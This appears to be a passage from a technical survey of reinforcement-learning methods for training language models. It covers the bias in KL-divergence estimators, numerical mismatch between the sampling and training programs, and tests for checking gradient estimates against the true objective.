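Developers often subtract a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, usually the model before training. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, which can stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out because their reward comes from a program that checks answers, and the program doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes.

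The exact divergence requires a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers they have sampled. With $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled token $y$, two common estimators are

$$\text{K1}=-\log r,\qquad\text{K3}=r-1-\log r.$$

K1 and K3 are both unbiased estimates of the divergence when the samples come from the policy itself. The divergence is the mean of K1, and K3 adds $r-1$, which has mean zero. K3 is never negative and usually has lower variance than K1.

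An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still have a biased gradient. The average of an estimator $k$ depends on the policy's parameters in two ways, because they affect both the value of $k$ for each token and how often the policy chooses that token. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

If a developer puts $k$ in the loss, automatic differentiation holds the sampled tokens fixed and returns only the first term. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives only the second term, because the algorithm then treats $k$ as a plain number. Contrastive divergence similarly omits a term.

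### A two-token example

Suppose the model's vocabulary has only two tokens. The policy gives the first a probability of 0.05, and the reference gives it 0.5. K1 is −2.30 for the first token and 0.64 for the second, while K3 is 6.70 for the first and 0.17 for the second. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both estimators average 0.49, the true divergence.

Now differentiate with respect to the first token's logit. The gradient of $\log\pi$ is 0.95 when the policy samples the first token and −0.05 when it samples the second. The true gradient of the divergence is

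$$0.05\times0.95\times(-2.30-0.64)\approx-0.14.$$

The optimiser minimises the penalty, so a negative gradient raises the first token's probability towards 0.5, as it should. The four ways of using the estimators give:

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0.05 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.45 | 3.45 |
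| K3 in the reward | +0.31 | 1.93 |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average, because its expected gradient is $0.05\times0.95-0.95\times0.05=0$. This is the first term in the product rule, so K1 in the reward provides the whole gradient. For K3 neither term is zero, and the correct gradient is their sum, −0.45 + 0.31 = −0.14.

Putting K3 in the reward gives the penalty's gradient the wrong sign. The first token has a large K3 value because the policy chooses it too rarely, and subtracting that value from the reward makes the policy choose it even less often. When the reference probability is one half, the sign is wrong at every policy probability except one half.

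Using K3 in the loss gives the exact gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence with the two distributions swapped. For a single logit, this gradient is the policy probability minus the reference probability, or 0.05 − 0.5. In the two-token case it always has the right sign, though not the right size.

A biased estimator can also have an unbiased gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) considers $\tfrac12(\log r)^2$, often called K2. In the example, K2 averages 0.33 instead of the correct 0.49. Its gradient is $-\log r\,\nabla\log\pi$, the same as from putting K1 in the reward, so the gradient's average of −0.14 is correct.

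### Where the swapped penalty leads

With no reward, both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference. Tang and Munos show that with a reward they lead to different policies:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad\pi^*_{\text{swapped}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities. If $\beta=1$, the intended penalty leads to a probability of 73% for the better action and the swapped one to 71%. If $\beta=0.1$, the intended penalty leaves the worse action a probability of 0.005%, and the swapped one leaves it 4.8%.

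Their experiments with language models show the same dependence on distance. When they trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on MATH questions, the policy stayed near the reference, and K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar rewards for the same divergence. In another test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters by minimising the divergence alone. The two models started far apart, and K3 in the loss reduced the divergence little, while the correct gradient for each token reduced it steadily.

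Even that gradient was incomplete. An early token affects which later tokens the model is likely to write, and so changes the later penalties, but a penalty that treats each token separately leaves out this effect. Including it reduced the divergence faster, especially when the researchers also used a baseline to reduce the noise.

### Which combinations trained stably

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared the four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training questions, using fresh answers from the current policy and penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

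| Estimator and position | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
| K1 in the loss | biased | unstable at some strengths |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| K3 in the loss | biased | stable |

The size of the bias therefore doesn't predict failure on its own. In the two-token example, K3 has errors of similar size in the loss (0.31) and in the reward (0.45), but the error in the loss strengthens the pull towards the reference, while the error in the reward reverses it. Variance doesn't predict failure either, since K3 in the loss has the highest variance of the four in that example and still pulls towards the reference.

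On average, K1 in the loss should behave like no penalty at all, so its instability needs another explanation. Shah and colleagues suggest that it adds harmful noise. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, the other three combinations contribute nothing for any sample, but K1 in the loss still contributes $\beta\,\nabla\log\pi$. This is equivalent to raising the reward baseline by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and rewards of 0 and 1, no answer has a positive advantage, so the updates make even the right answers less likely. As in the earlier experiments with baselines, updates with the same average can affect training very differently.

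Training was stable with K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better models on all the tests, which covered mathematics and college-level physics, chemistry and biology. At a penalty strength of 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues also measured the swapped divergence and the randomness of the policies, but neither explained the difference.

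A further test supports the view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. With K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, Qwen trained stably and outperformed the version with K3 in the loss alone. This run used one model, one penalty strength and 150 training steps.

Even an unbiased penalty can hurt performance. Weaker penalties generally gave better results, and a smaller Qwen model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs did best with no penalty.

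The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. All four combinations are biased in this setting. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen models on CountDown and MATH with answers up to 20 updates old. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

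## When the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities

Answers can come from the wrong distribution even in synchronous training, because the program that generates them and the program that computes the gradients assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This training-inference mismatch biases the policy gradient and can ruin a run even when its reward, loss and data are sound.

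### Why two programs disagree

Developers use separate programs for sampling and training because it is faster. A sampler such as vLLM generates answers to many questions at once, one token at a time, and needs no gradients. A trainer such as FSDP processes each finished answer in one pass and prepares for backpropagation. Both load the same weights and follow the same formulas, but they do the arithmetic in a different order.

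The order of addition matters because computers round the results. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a program rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order can change even within one program, because kernels (the routines that run on a graphics processor) may split a sum differently when they process more texts together. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, magnify the differences because a tiny rounding error can send a token to a different subnetwork.

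*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the sampler's and trainer's token probabilities on a sentence by Qwen3-8B that began "The problem states that". The probabilities nearly matched at most tokens, but where the sampler had written "that", the trainer's most likely token was a colon with line breaks. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1, which means their probabilities differed by a factor of nearly 2.7.

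Stale weights add a second, often larger gap. An asynchronous sampler keeps writing with the weights it last received while the trainer moves on.

### How the gap biases the gradient

Let $q$ be the sampler's distribution and $p$ the trainer's. The score-function estimator requires answers from $p$, but the answers come from $q$. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the resulting update at each prefix, the text before the next token. If $s=\nabla\log p$ is the next token's score and $a$ the expected advantage after that token, the update averages

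$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[a]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\mathrm{Cov}_q(a,s).$$

The first term is the drift. With answers from the trainer's own distribution it would be zero, because the score averages zero under $p$.

Suppose there are two possible tokens. The trainer gives the first a probability of 0.5, and the sampler gives it 0.6. The scores with respect to the first token's logit are 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second, so they average 0.1 under the sampler. If both tokens lead to an advantage of 1, they are equally good and the true gradient is zero. But the update averages 0.1, which pulls the trainer's probability towards the sampler's 0.6. If both lead to an advantage of −1, the update pushes the trainer's probability away from 0.6.

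Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the drift. The advantages then average zero over a question's answers, but the expected advantage is still positive for a prefix on the way to a right answer and negative for one that contains a mistake.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed one of the two standard corrections, truncated importance weights, in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*. These weights multiply each token's update by $p/q$, up to a cap that is often 2. Without the cap, the weights in the example are 0.83 and 1.25, and the drift disappears. The cap limits the variance but restores some drift on tokens to which the sampler gives a much lower probability than the trainer does.

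Marek and Ryabinin's score centring instead subtracts the average score under the sampler. In the example, the scores become 0.4 and −0.6, which average zero under the sampler. No weight can become extreme, and the correction is zero when the two distributions agree. However, the remaining covariance between reward and score is still averaged over the sampler's distribution. If the first token has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, the exact gradient is 0.25, the uncorrected update averages 0.30 and the centred update averages 0.24.

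Both methods correct the choice of the next token but not of the prefix, so errors can still build up along an answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the gradient's error is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length.

### A sampler that matches the trainer exactly

Training can fail for many reasons, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the mismatch caused it. To isolate the effect, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities equal the trainer's to the last bit. It uses the trainer's model code, and its kernels always add numbers in the same order.

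They compared it with vLLM by training with plain REINFORCE and one update per batch, so neither clipping nor stale weights could affect the result. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and the validation questions came from AIME 2024.

| Sampler | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, around step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
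| VeXact, highest reported | 0.753 | 0.534 |

This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse, although the large-model comparison used only one random seed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without mixture-of-experts layers was also less stable with vLLM.

Zhong and colleagues then trained the smaller model with GRPO, whose importance weights use the probability each token had before the first step on a batch. Developers can have the trainer recompute that probability or use the one the sampler recorded. Both choices failed with vLLM. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Results from two more random seeds led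 to the same conclusion.

During the first 700 steps of the failing run with recomputed probabilities, the K1 and K3 estimates of the KL divergence stayed almost flat. They compared the trainer's probabilities before and after an update and did not use the sampler's. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the trainer gives it 0.5 both before and after the update, K1 and K3 are both zero despite the gap. K1 can also be positive for one token and negative for another, so errors may cancel over a batch. When Zhong and colleagues separated tokens by the sign of their advantage, they saw that recomputing the probabilities had shifted the loss in opposite directions for the two groups, more strongly for tokens with negative advantages.

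Using the sampler's recorded probabilities gives the correct denominator, but the trainer still computes the gradient with its own arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues argue that the optimiser exploits numerical artefacts of that arithmetic, making changes that look like progress in the trainer but don't improve the text the sampler generates. On this account, the trainer's probabilities are a proxy for the sampler's.

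As evidence, they checked whether updates moved each token's probability in the direction of its advantage. Over the first ten steps of training the small model on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probability moved the wrong way for 17.3% of tokens, compared with none when using VeXact.

The test shows that many updates don't carry over as intended, but it doesn't show that the optimiser favours the artefacts. If an update raises a log-probability by 0.001 and rounding shifts it by 0.01 in a random direction, the sign will be wrong almost half the time even if the optimiser exploits nothing. The test also counts only signs, so a negligible change has the same weight as a large one. The collapse is better evidence that the errors matter.

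### Separating rounding from stale weights

A correction that works for rounding may fail for stale weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu Li, Yufa Zhou and Tian Lan, explains why by splitting the gap in two. The trainer makes one extra pass with the sampler's old weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, which gives

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

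Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.40, the trainer gives it 0.41 with the same weights, and the updated trainer gives it 0.50. Of the total log-probability gap of 0.22 nats, 0.20 comes from the lag in weights and 0.02 from the difference in arithmetic.

Li, Zhou and Lan trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown for 40 steps, with three runs per setting. One sampler stored its weights in 8 bits, which enlarges the rounding errors. Another kept the initial weights for the whole run. The 8-bit sampler's numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token, while the discrepancy caused by the other sampler's outdated weights grew a hundredfold.

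The table shows the results for the model with 0.6 billion parameters. Deviation is the KL divergence from a model trained without mismatch, divided by the KL divergence between two such models from separate runs. Values near 1 are therefore as good as can be expected. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without mismatch.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler: deviation | 8-bit sampler: accuracy | Stale sampler: deviation | Stale sampler: accuracy |
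|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Weights and centring | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

For rounding errors, centring is enough. For stale weights, importance weights matter more, and the combination works best.

Score centring alone fails when the sampler is stale. Suppose the sampler still gives a good token a probability of 0.5, but the trainer has already raised it to 0.99. If the good token has a reward of 1 and the only alternative has a reward of 0, the exact gradient is about 0.01, because there is little left to learn. Score centring gives 0.25, as if the trainer were still at 0.5. This moves the trainer further from the sampler and makes the next update even less appropriate. Importance weights of 1.98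 for the good token and 0.02 for the alternative restore the correct gradient.

Li, Zhou and Lan describe this as a feedback loop. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in the weights since the sampler last received them, $g_k$ the correct gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. To first order,

$$\Delta_{k+1}=(I-\eta M)\,\Delta_k+\eta\,g_k,$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the correction. If $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, the error grows in that direction. Growth of 10% a step, for instance, multiplies an error by 45 over 40 steps, whereas a constant bias adds the same amount each time. Copying the trainer's weights to the sampler resets $\Delta$ to zero.

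The measurements are evidence for the loop. With score centring, the mean lag at step 20 was −0.66 nats for tokens with negative advantages and −0.37 nats for tokens with positive advantages, so the trainer had lowered the probabilities of the negative-advantage tokens further. With importance weights, the two groups had about the same lag. Runs at half the learning rate followed the same curve when plotted against the learning rate times the number of steps, as the equation predicts.

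The table's poor result for PPO clipping depends on which weights the clipping uses as its reference. These runs measured the change in each token's probability from the trainer's weights just before the batch, which leaves out the lag that had already built up, whereas measuring from the sampler's weights includes it.

### When importance weights fail

Importance weights break the loop only while the sampler's and trainer's distributions stay close. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the deviation began to rise at step 11, just as the effective sample size fell below one half. It reached 24 by step 20 and 152 by step 30. Accuracy fell from 33.4% before training to 0.5% at the end. By then, a few tokens had such large ratios that capping them at 2 removed much of the necessary correction.

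The discrepancy-lag correction of Li, Zhou and Lan therefore treats the numerical discrepancy and the lag separately. It centres the discrepancy, clips the lag relative to the sampler's weights, and sends new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half. On the same model, it ended with a deviation of 0.6 and an accuracy of 51.9%, compared with 57.6% without mismatch. Each run needed only one extra copy of the weights.

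Without that copy, two of three runs fell below their initial accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. The deviation stayed near 1 in these runs because the researchers measured it on prefixes from the initial model, and the trainer had changed most on text that the initial model rarely wrote.

The threshold of one half has been observed but not proved, and the full method wasn't always the most accurate. In single runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 49.6%, while weights with centring reached 51.8%. Score centring alone reached 51.4% despite a deviation of 89, so a large deviation doesn't always mean poor accuracy. The full method also took 113 seconds per step, compared with 50 for ordinary training that updated the sampler every time, though about 19 of the 113 seconds came from a redundant calculation. The correction is worthwhile only if letting the sampler fall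 behind saves more time elsewhere than the correction adds.

### Where to cap the weights

Truncated weights prevented a collapse in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but made collapses happen sooner in tests reported in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason is that a fixed cap mostly affects rare tokens.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a different cap from the way numerical errors arise. They measure the gap in log-odds,

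$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac pq=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

On the mixture-of-experts model they examined, the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the token's probability, but the effect of $\varepsilon$ on the weight did. If $e^\varepsilon=3$, a token with $p=0.9$ has a weight of 1.2, and a token with $p=0.1$ has a weight of 2.8. A fixed cap of 2 therefore truncates the rare token's weight but not the common one's, although the mismatch $\varepsilon$ between the two programs is the same for both.

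Calibrated importance sampling instead caps $e^\varepsilon$, which amounts to capping the weight at $1+\lambda(1-p)$. With the default $\lambda=2.3$, the caps in the example are 1.23 and 3.07, so neither weight changes. It matters which tokens are truncated. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated one, but reduced average accuracy to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%.

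The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs. IcePop ignores any token whose weight falls outside a fixed range, and FP16 is a more precise number format.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
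| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated weights | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Calibrated weights had the highest average on all three models, but their lead over IcePop was under one percentage point and depended on $\lambda$. On the first model, the other values of $\lambda$ that Yu and colleagues tried gave at most 34.1%, slightly less than IcePop. They didn't include score centring in the comparison.

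### More precise numbers

Another approach is to reduce the discrepancy itself. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that its root cause is the BF16 number format. BF16 and FP16 both have 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16, so FP16 rounding is eight times finer. With FP16, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. FP16's much narrower range can cause small gradients to round to zero, but standard training software can prevent this by rescaling the loss.

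To test the change, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 MATH questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. Truncated importance weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but didn't prevent the collapse. A method that discards whole answers with large weights was stable and reached 95%. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered.

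Qi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to a deployment gap. Gradient corrections still optimise the trainer's version of the model, while users get the sampler's version. The method that discards answers also learns slowly because its weights are noisy, so the difference between 95% and 99% isn't due to the deployment gap alone.

### Precision or optimisation dynamics?

Zhang and colleagues dispute that precision is the root cause. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch, so there was no policy lag. The run still collapsed around step 300, after the mismatch and the gradient's noise had grown together. Cutting the learning rate tenfold kept the mismatch low, even though the arithmetic was the same. Switching to FP16 didn't prevent a similar collapse.

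They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects, and propose lowering the learning rate before this happens. They use a sudden rise in answer length as a warning sign, which appeared at about step 110 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The schedule first halves the learning rate after about 1.8 times that many steps, then keeps halving it at the same interval until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. This stabilised both models, as well as the FP16 run. The factor of 1.8 comes from only these two models, and on the smaller one, waiting 250 steps instead of 204 only delayed the collapse.

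The FP16 collapse shows that finer rounding isn't always enough, but the mismatch may still have caused the collapse, because FP16 only reduces it. With VeXact, which removes the mismatch entirely, training stayed stable without a new schedule. The success of a lower learning rate doesn't show that the arithmetic is harmless, because a small numerical error may start the problem and training may then amplify it. In that case, removing the error or lowering the learning rate can work.

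Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch grow over hundreds of steps, which is harder to reconcile with the constant discrepancy that Li, Zhou and Lan measured. However, Li, Zhou and Lan's runs lasted only 40 steps. In 2025, Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before training collapsed, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 0 and the other a probability near 1, even though both used identical weights.

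The 2026 trust-region study, which shares its first author with the FP16 paper, gives more weight to the dynamics. In its tests, methods without a limit on policy changes collapsed even at very low learning rates. Blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a negative advantage was enough to stabilise training, though these never exceeded 0.5% of all updates. Training collapsed again when the limit measured changes from the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's. Running VeXact in Zhang and colleagues' set-up would test more directly whether the collapse there needs any numerical mismatch.

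## Detecting that the estimate has parted from the objective

An optimiser's loss often keeps improving after the true objective has stopped, so engineers need a separate measurement to find the error. They commonly use six kinds of test.

| Test | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a reference gradient | a slower, more accurate estimator and many samples | bias at the tested point | errors that both estimators share |
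| Compare predicted and actual improvement | the true objective before and after a step | wrong slopes along the step, steps that are too long | directions that the step leaves out |
| Change the fidelity | repeat runs at two or more times the cost | truncation, rounding and small-sample bias | errors that are the same at every fidelity |
| Measure held-out cases | the true objective on reserved cases | over-optimisation | an error floor that the run approaches steadily |
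| Inspect importance weights | almost nothing extra | domination by a few samples | regions that no sample reaches |
| Compare several fitted models | several times the fitting cost | predictions that the data leave open | errors that all the models make |

### Comparing with a reference gradient

The most direct test holds the parameters fixed, runs the cheap estimator and a reference estimator many times, and compares their averages. Suppose there is one parameter and the reference is exact. The cheap estimator has a bias of 0.05, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average of $N$ estimates has a standard error of $1/\sqrt N$, so the bias equals three standard errors when

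$$N=\left(\frac{3}{0.05}\right)^2=3{,}600.$$

With exactly that many samples, the measured bias exceeds three standard errors only half the time, because sampling error can push it either way. Exceeding that threshold nine times in ten takes about 7,300 samples. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many samples.

If the reference is equally noisy and uses its own samples, each estimator needs 7,200 draws. If both instead run on the same samples and their estimates have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the estimates has a variance of only 0.02, and 72 pairs are enough. Sharing samples suits comparing two versions of a loss, such as GRPO with and without the division by length, because both can use the same answers.

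With many parameters, engineers often report the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Noise alone lowers this number. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, approximate the expected cosine for a batch of $B$ samples as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here the alignment $c$ is the cosine between the estimator's average output and the true gradient. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single estimate, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of that average output. The formula holds because noise makes the estimate longer without changing its average component along the true gradient.

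Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, the true gradient has length 1, and an unbiased estimator has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each parameter. This estimator has a noise scale of 100. The table compares it with a biased estimator that has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1.

| Draws averaged | Cosine, unbiased estimator | Cosine, biased estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
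| 100 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A low cosine therefore doesn't prove bias. A better test is to increase the batch and see whether the cosine keeps rising towards 1 or levels off below it. For batches of fewer than about 420 draws, the biased estimator is the better guide.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined PPO and the related algorithm trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) on simulated robots. For a humanoid robot, they approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and measured its cosine similarity to estimates from smaller samples. At the usual sample size of about 2,000 pairs, the cosine was low, sometimes zero or negative, and it fell as training went on. It rose with more samples, so noise explains at least much of the mismatch. The agents kept improving nonetheless. For short steps of a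 fixed length, the expected gain is proportional to the expected cosine, so even a small positive average can add up to progress over many steps.

Wei and colleagues made similar measurements in 2026 with a better reference gradient. At each saved checkpoint, they sampled about two million trajectories from 256 starting states and split them into two independent halves. If the gradient estimates from the two halves have a cosine of $r$, their average has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$ with the true gradient. The measured cosine between halves was at least 0.986, so the reference's cosine with the true gradient for those starting states was about 0.996 or higher.

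On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale was 144 for episodes of 5 actions and 4,032 for episodes of 200. At the higher noise scale, even a perfectly aligned estimator has an expected cosine of only 0.45 with the true gradient for a batch of 1,024 trajectories. PPO's estimates, which rely on a learned critic, had lower alignment than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, but a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The training results were consistent with this trade-off between alignment and noise. PPO usually did better with small batches, while GRPO caught up or overtook it with large ones, at least against versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic.

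Such a reference takes a lot of computation. Two million trajectories would be enough for about 2,000 training updates at a batch size of 1,024. But smaller samples can make the cosine itself unreliable. *GradAlign* (February 2026), which shares its name with the curvature penalty for adversarial training, uses gradient cosines to choose training questions for a language model. It reports that scores from two random seeds had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 answers per question, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

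### Estimating the squared bias from two batches

The bias of a gradient with many parameters can be measured by subtracting the reference from the average estimate and squaring the length of the difference, but noise inflates the result. With the 10,000-parameter estimator above and an exact reference, averaging 1,000 draws leaves a squared difference of about 0.1 even though the bias is zero. That corresponds to a length of 0.32, almost a third of the true gradient's length.

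Two independent batches solve the problem. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences from the reference in each batch. Each is the bias $b$ plus its own noise, and because the two noises are independent and average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[D_1\cdot D_2]=\|b\|^2.$$

This is the same method as the separate draws that Rubab and colleagues use for the two factors of a squared loss. With 500 draws in each batch, the inner product averages 0 for the unbiased estimator, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A bias of length 0.1 would raise the average to 0.01, five times that standard deviation. A single result can be negative, which only means that the bias is too small to measure with that many draws. If the reference is noisy, each batch needs its own reference samples, because otherwise the reference's error enters both differences and adds its variance to the inner product.

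### Right direction, wrong length

The cosine does not measure the gradient's length, which can be badly wrong even when the direction is nearly perfect. Jolly and Xavier (2026) give an example in *Rank-Conditioned Sample Reuse for the Plackett–Luce Best-of-K Objective*, from systems that generate several candidates and keep the best. Standard estimators for this objective assume independent draws, but some samplers never produce the same candidate twice.

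Suppose there are three equally likely candidates with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the sampler draws two different ones. The true gradient with respect to the three logits is $(\tfrac5{18},-\tfrac5{36},-\tfrac5{36})$. The standard estimator has a mean of $(\tfrac29,-\tfrac19,-\tfrac19)$, which is four fifths of the true gradient. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1, and taking more samples does not remove the difference in their lengths.

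In a July 2026 check with eight candidates, Jolly and Xavier varied the number of draws and how unequal the probabilities were. Across 65 settings, the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient never fell below 0.926, but the median relative error was about 0.82, meaning the difference between the two was typically about 82% as long as the true gradient. The largest relative errors occurred where the true gradient was close to zero. Jolly and Xavier describe the check as an illustration on one toy problem, and the estimate's direction could be less accurate elsewhere.

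If an estimator gets the length of every gradient wrong by the same factor, only the effective step size changes, and optimisers that rescale their gradients largely cancel the change. The error matters when it varies between the parts of a batch. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is 1 on one question and −0.9 on another, so the correct total is 0.1. If the estimator returns 0.8 for the first and −0.9 for the second, the total is −0.1, which has the wrong sign even though both estimates have the right sign.

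The mean squared error measures errors in both the length and direction of the gradient, but it combines bias and variance into one number. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, by this measure, eight answers per question were enough to bring GRPO's gradient close to that of an idealised "oracle" estimator. A thorough comparison reports the gradients' alignment, the ratio of their lengths and the noise separately.

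### Predicted and actual improvement

Another test uses the value of the true objective instead of its gradient. It takes a step $s$ and compares the resulting fall in $f$ with the fall that the surrogate $m$ predicted:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{f(\theta)-f(\theta+s)}{m(\theta)-m(\theta+s)}.$$

Classical trust-region methods follow a surrogate only within a limited distance of the current point, and they use this ratio to accept or reject each step and adjust the limit. A common version rejects the step if the ratio is negative or close to zero. It cuts the limit to a quarter when the ratio is below 0.25, keeps it when the ratio is between 0.25 and 0.75, and doubles it when the ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the limit.

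Suppose the surrogate predicts that a step of $s$ changes the objective by $-2s+\tfrac12s^2$, while the true change is $-2s+2s^2$. The surrogate has the right slope but underestimates the curvature. With an initial limit of 2, the method proceeds as follows:

| Step | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Ratio | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | reject, cut the limit to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.57 | accept, keep the limit |

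Shrinking the step further brings the ratio towards 1, because only the curvature was wrong. If the gradient estimate $g$ is wrong, the ratio for a step along $-g$ approaches $g\cdot\nabla f/\|g\|^2$ as the step shrinks. For the true gradient $(3,1)$ and the estimate $(1,-2)$ from the first section, that limit is 0.2. A ratio that stays away from 1 as the steps shrink is evidence that the gradient estimate is wrong.

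A ratio of 1 is weaker evidence, because the test measures only along the step. If the estimate is $(3,0)$, the ratio approaches 1 even though the estimate omits the gradient's second entry.

Noise can also lower the ratio even when the estimator is unbiased. When one batch supplies both the step and the prediction, the predicted gain is proportional to $\|g\|^2$, which noise inflates by a factor of $1+\nu/B$. With a noise scale of 4,032 and 1,024 trajectories, the average actual gain is 20% of the average prediction, ignoring curvature. Predicting the gain with a gradient from a second, independent batch removes the inflation.

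One can also ask how much harm noise could do. For an unbiased gradient of an objective $J$ that training maximises, *h1* (2025), a paper on training language models for longer reasoning, gives the expected gain per update as at least

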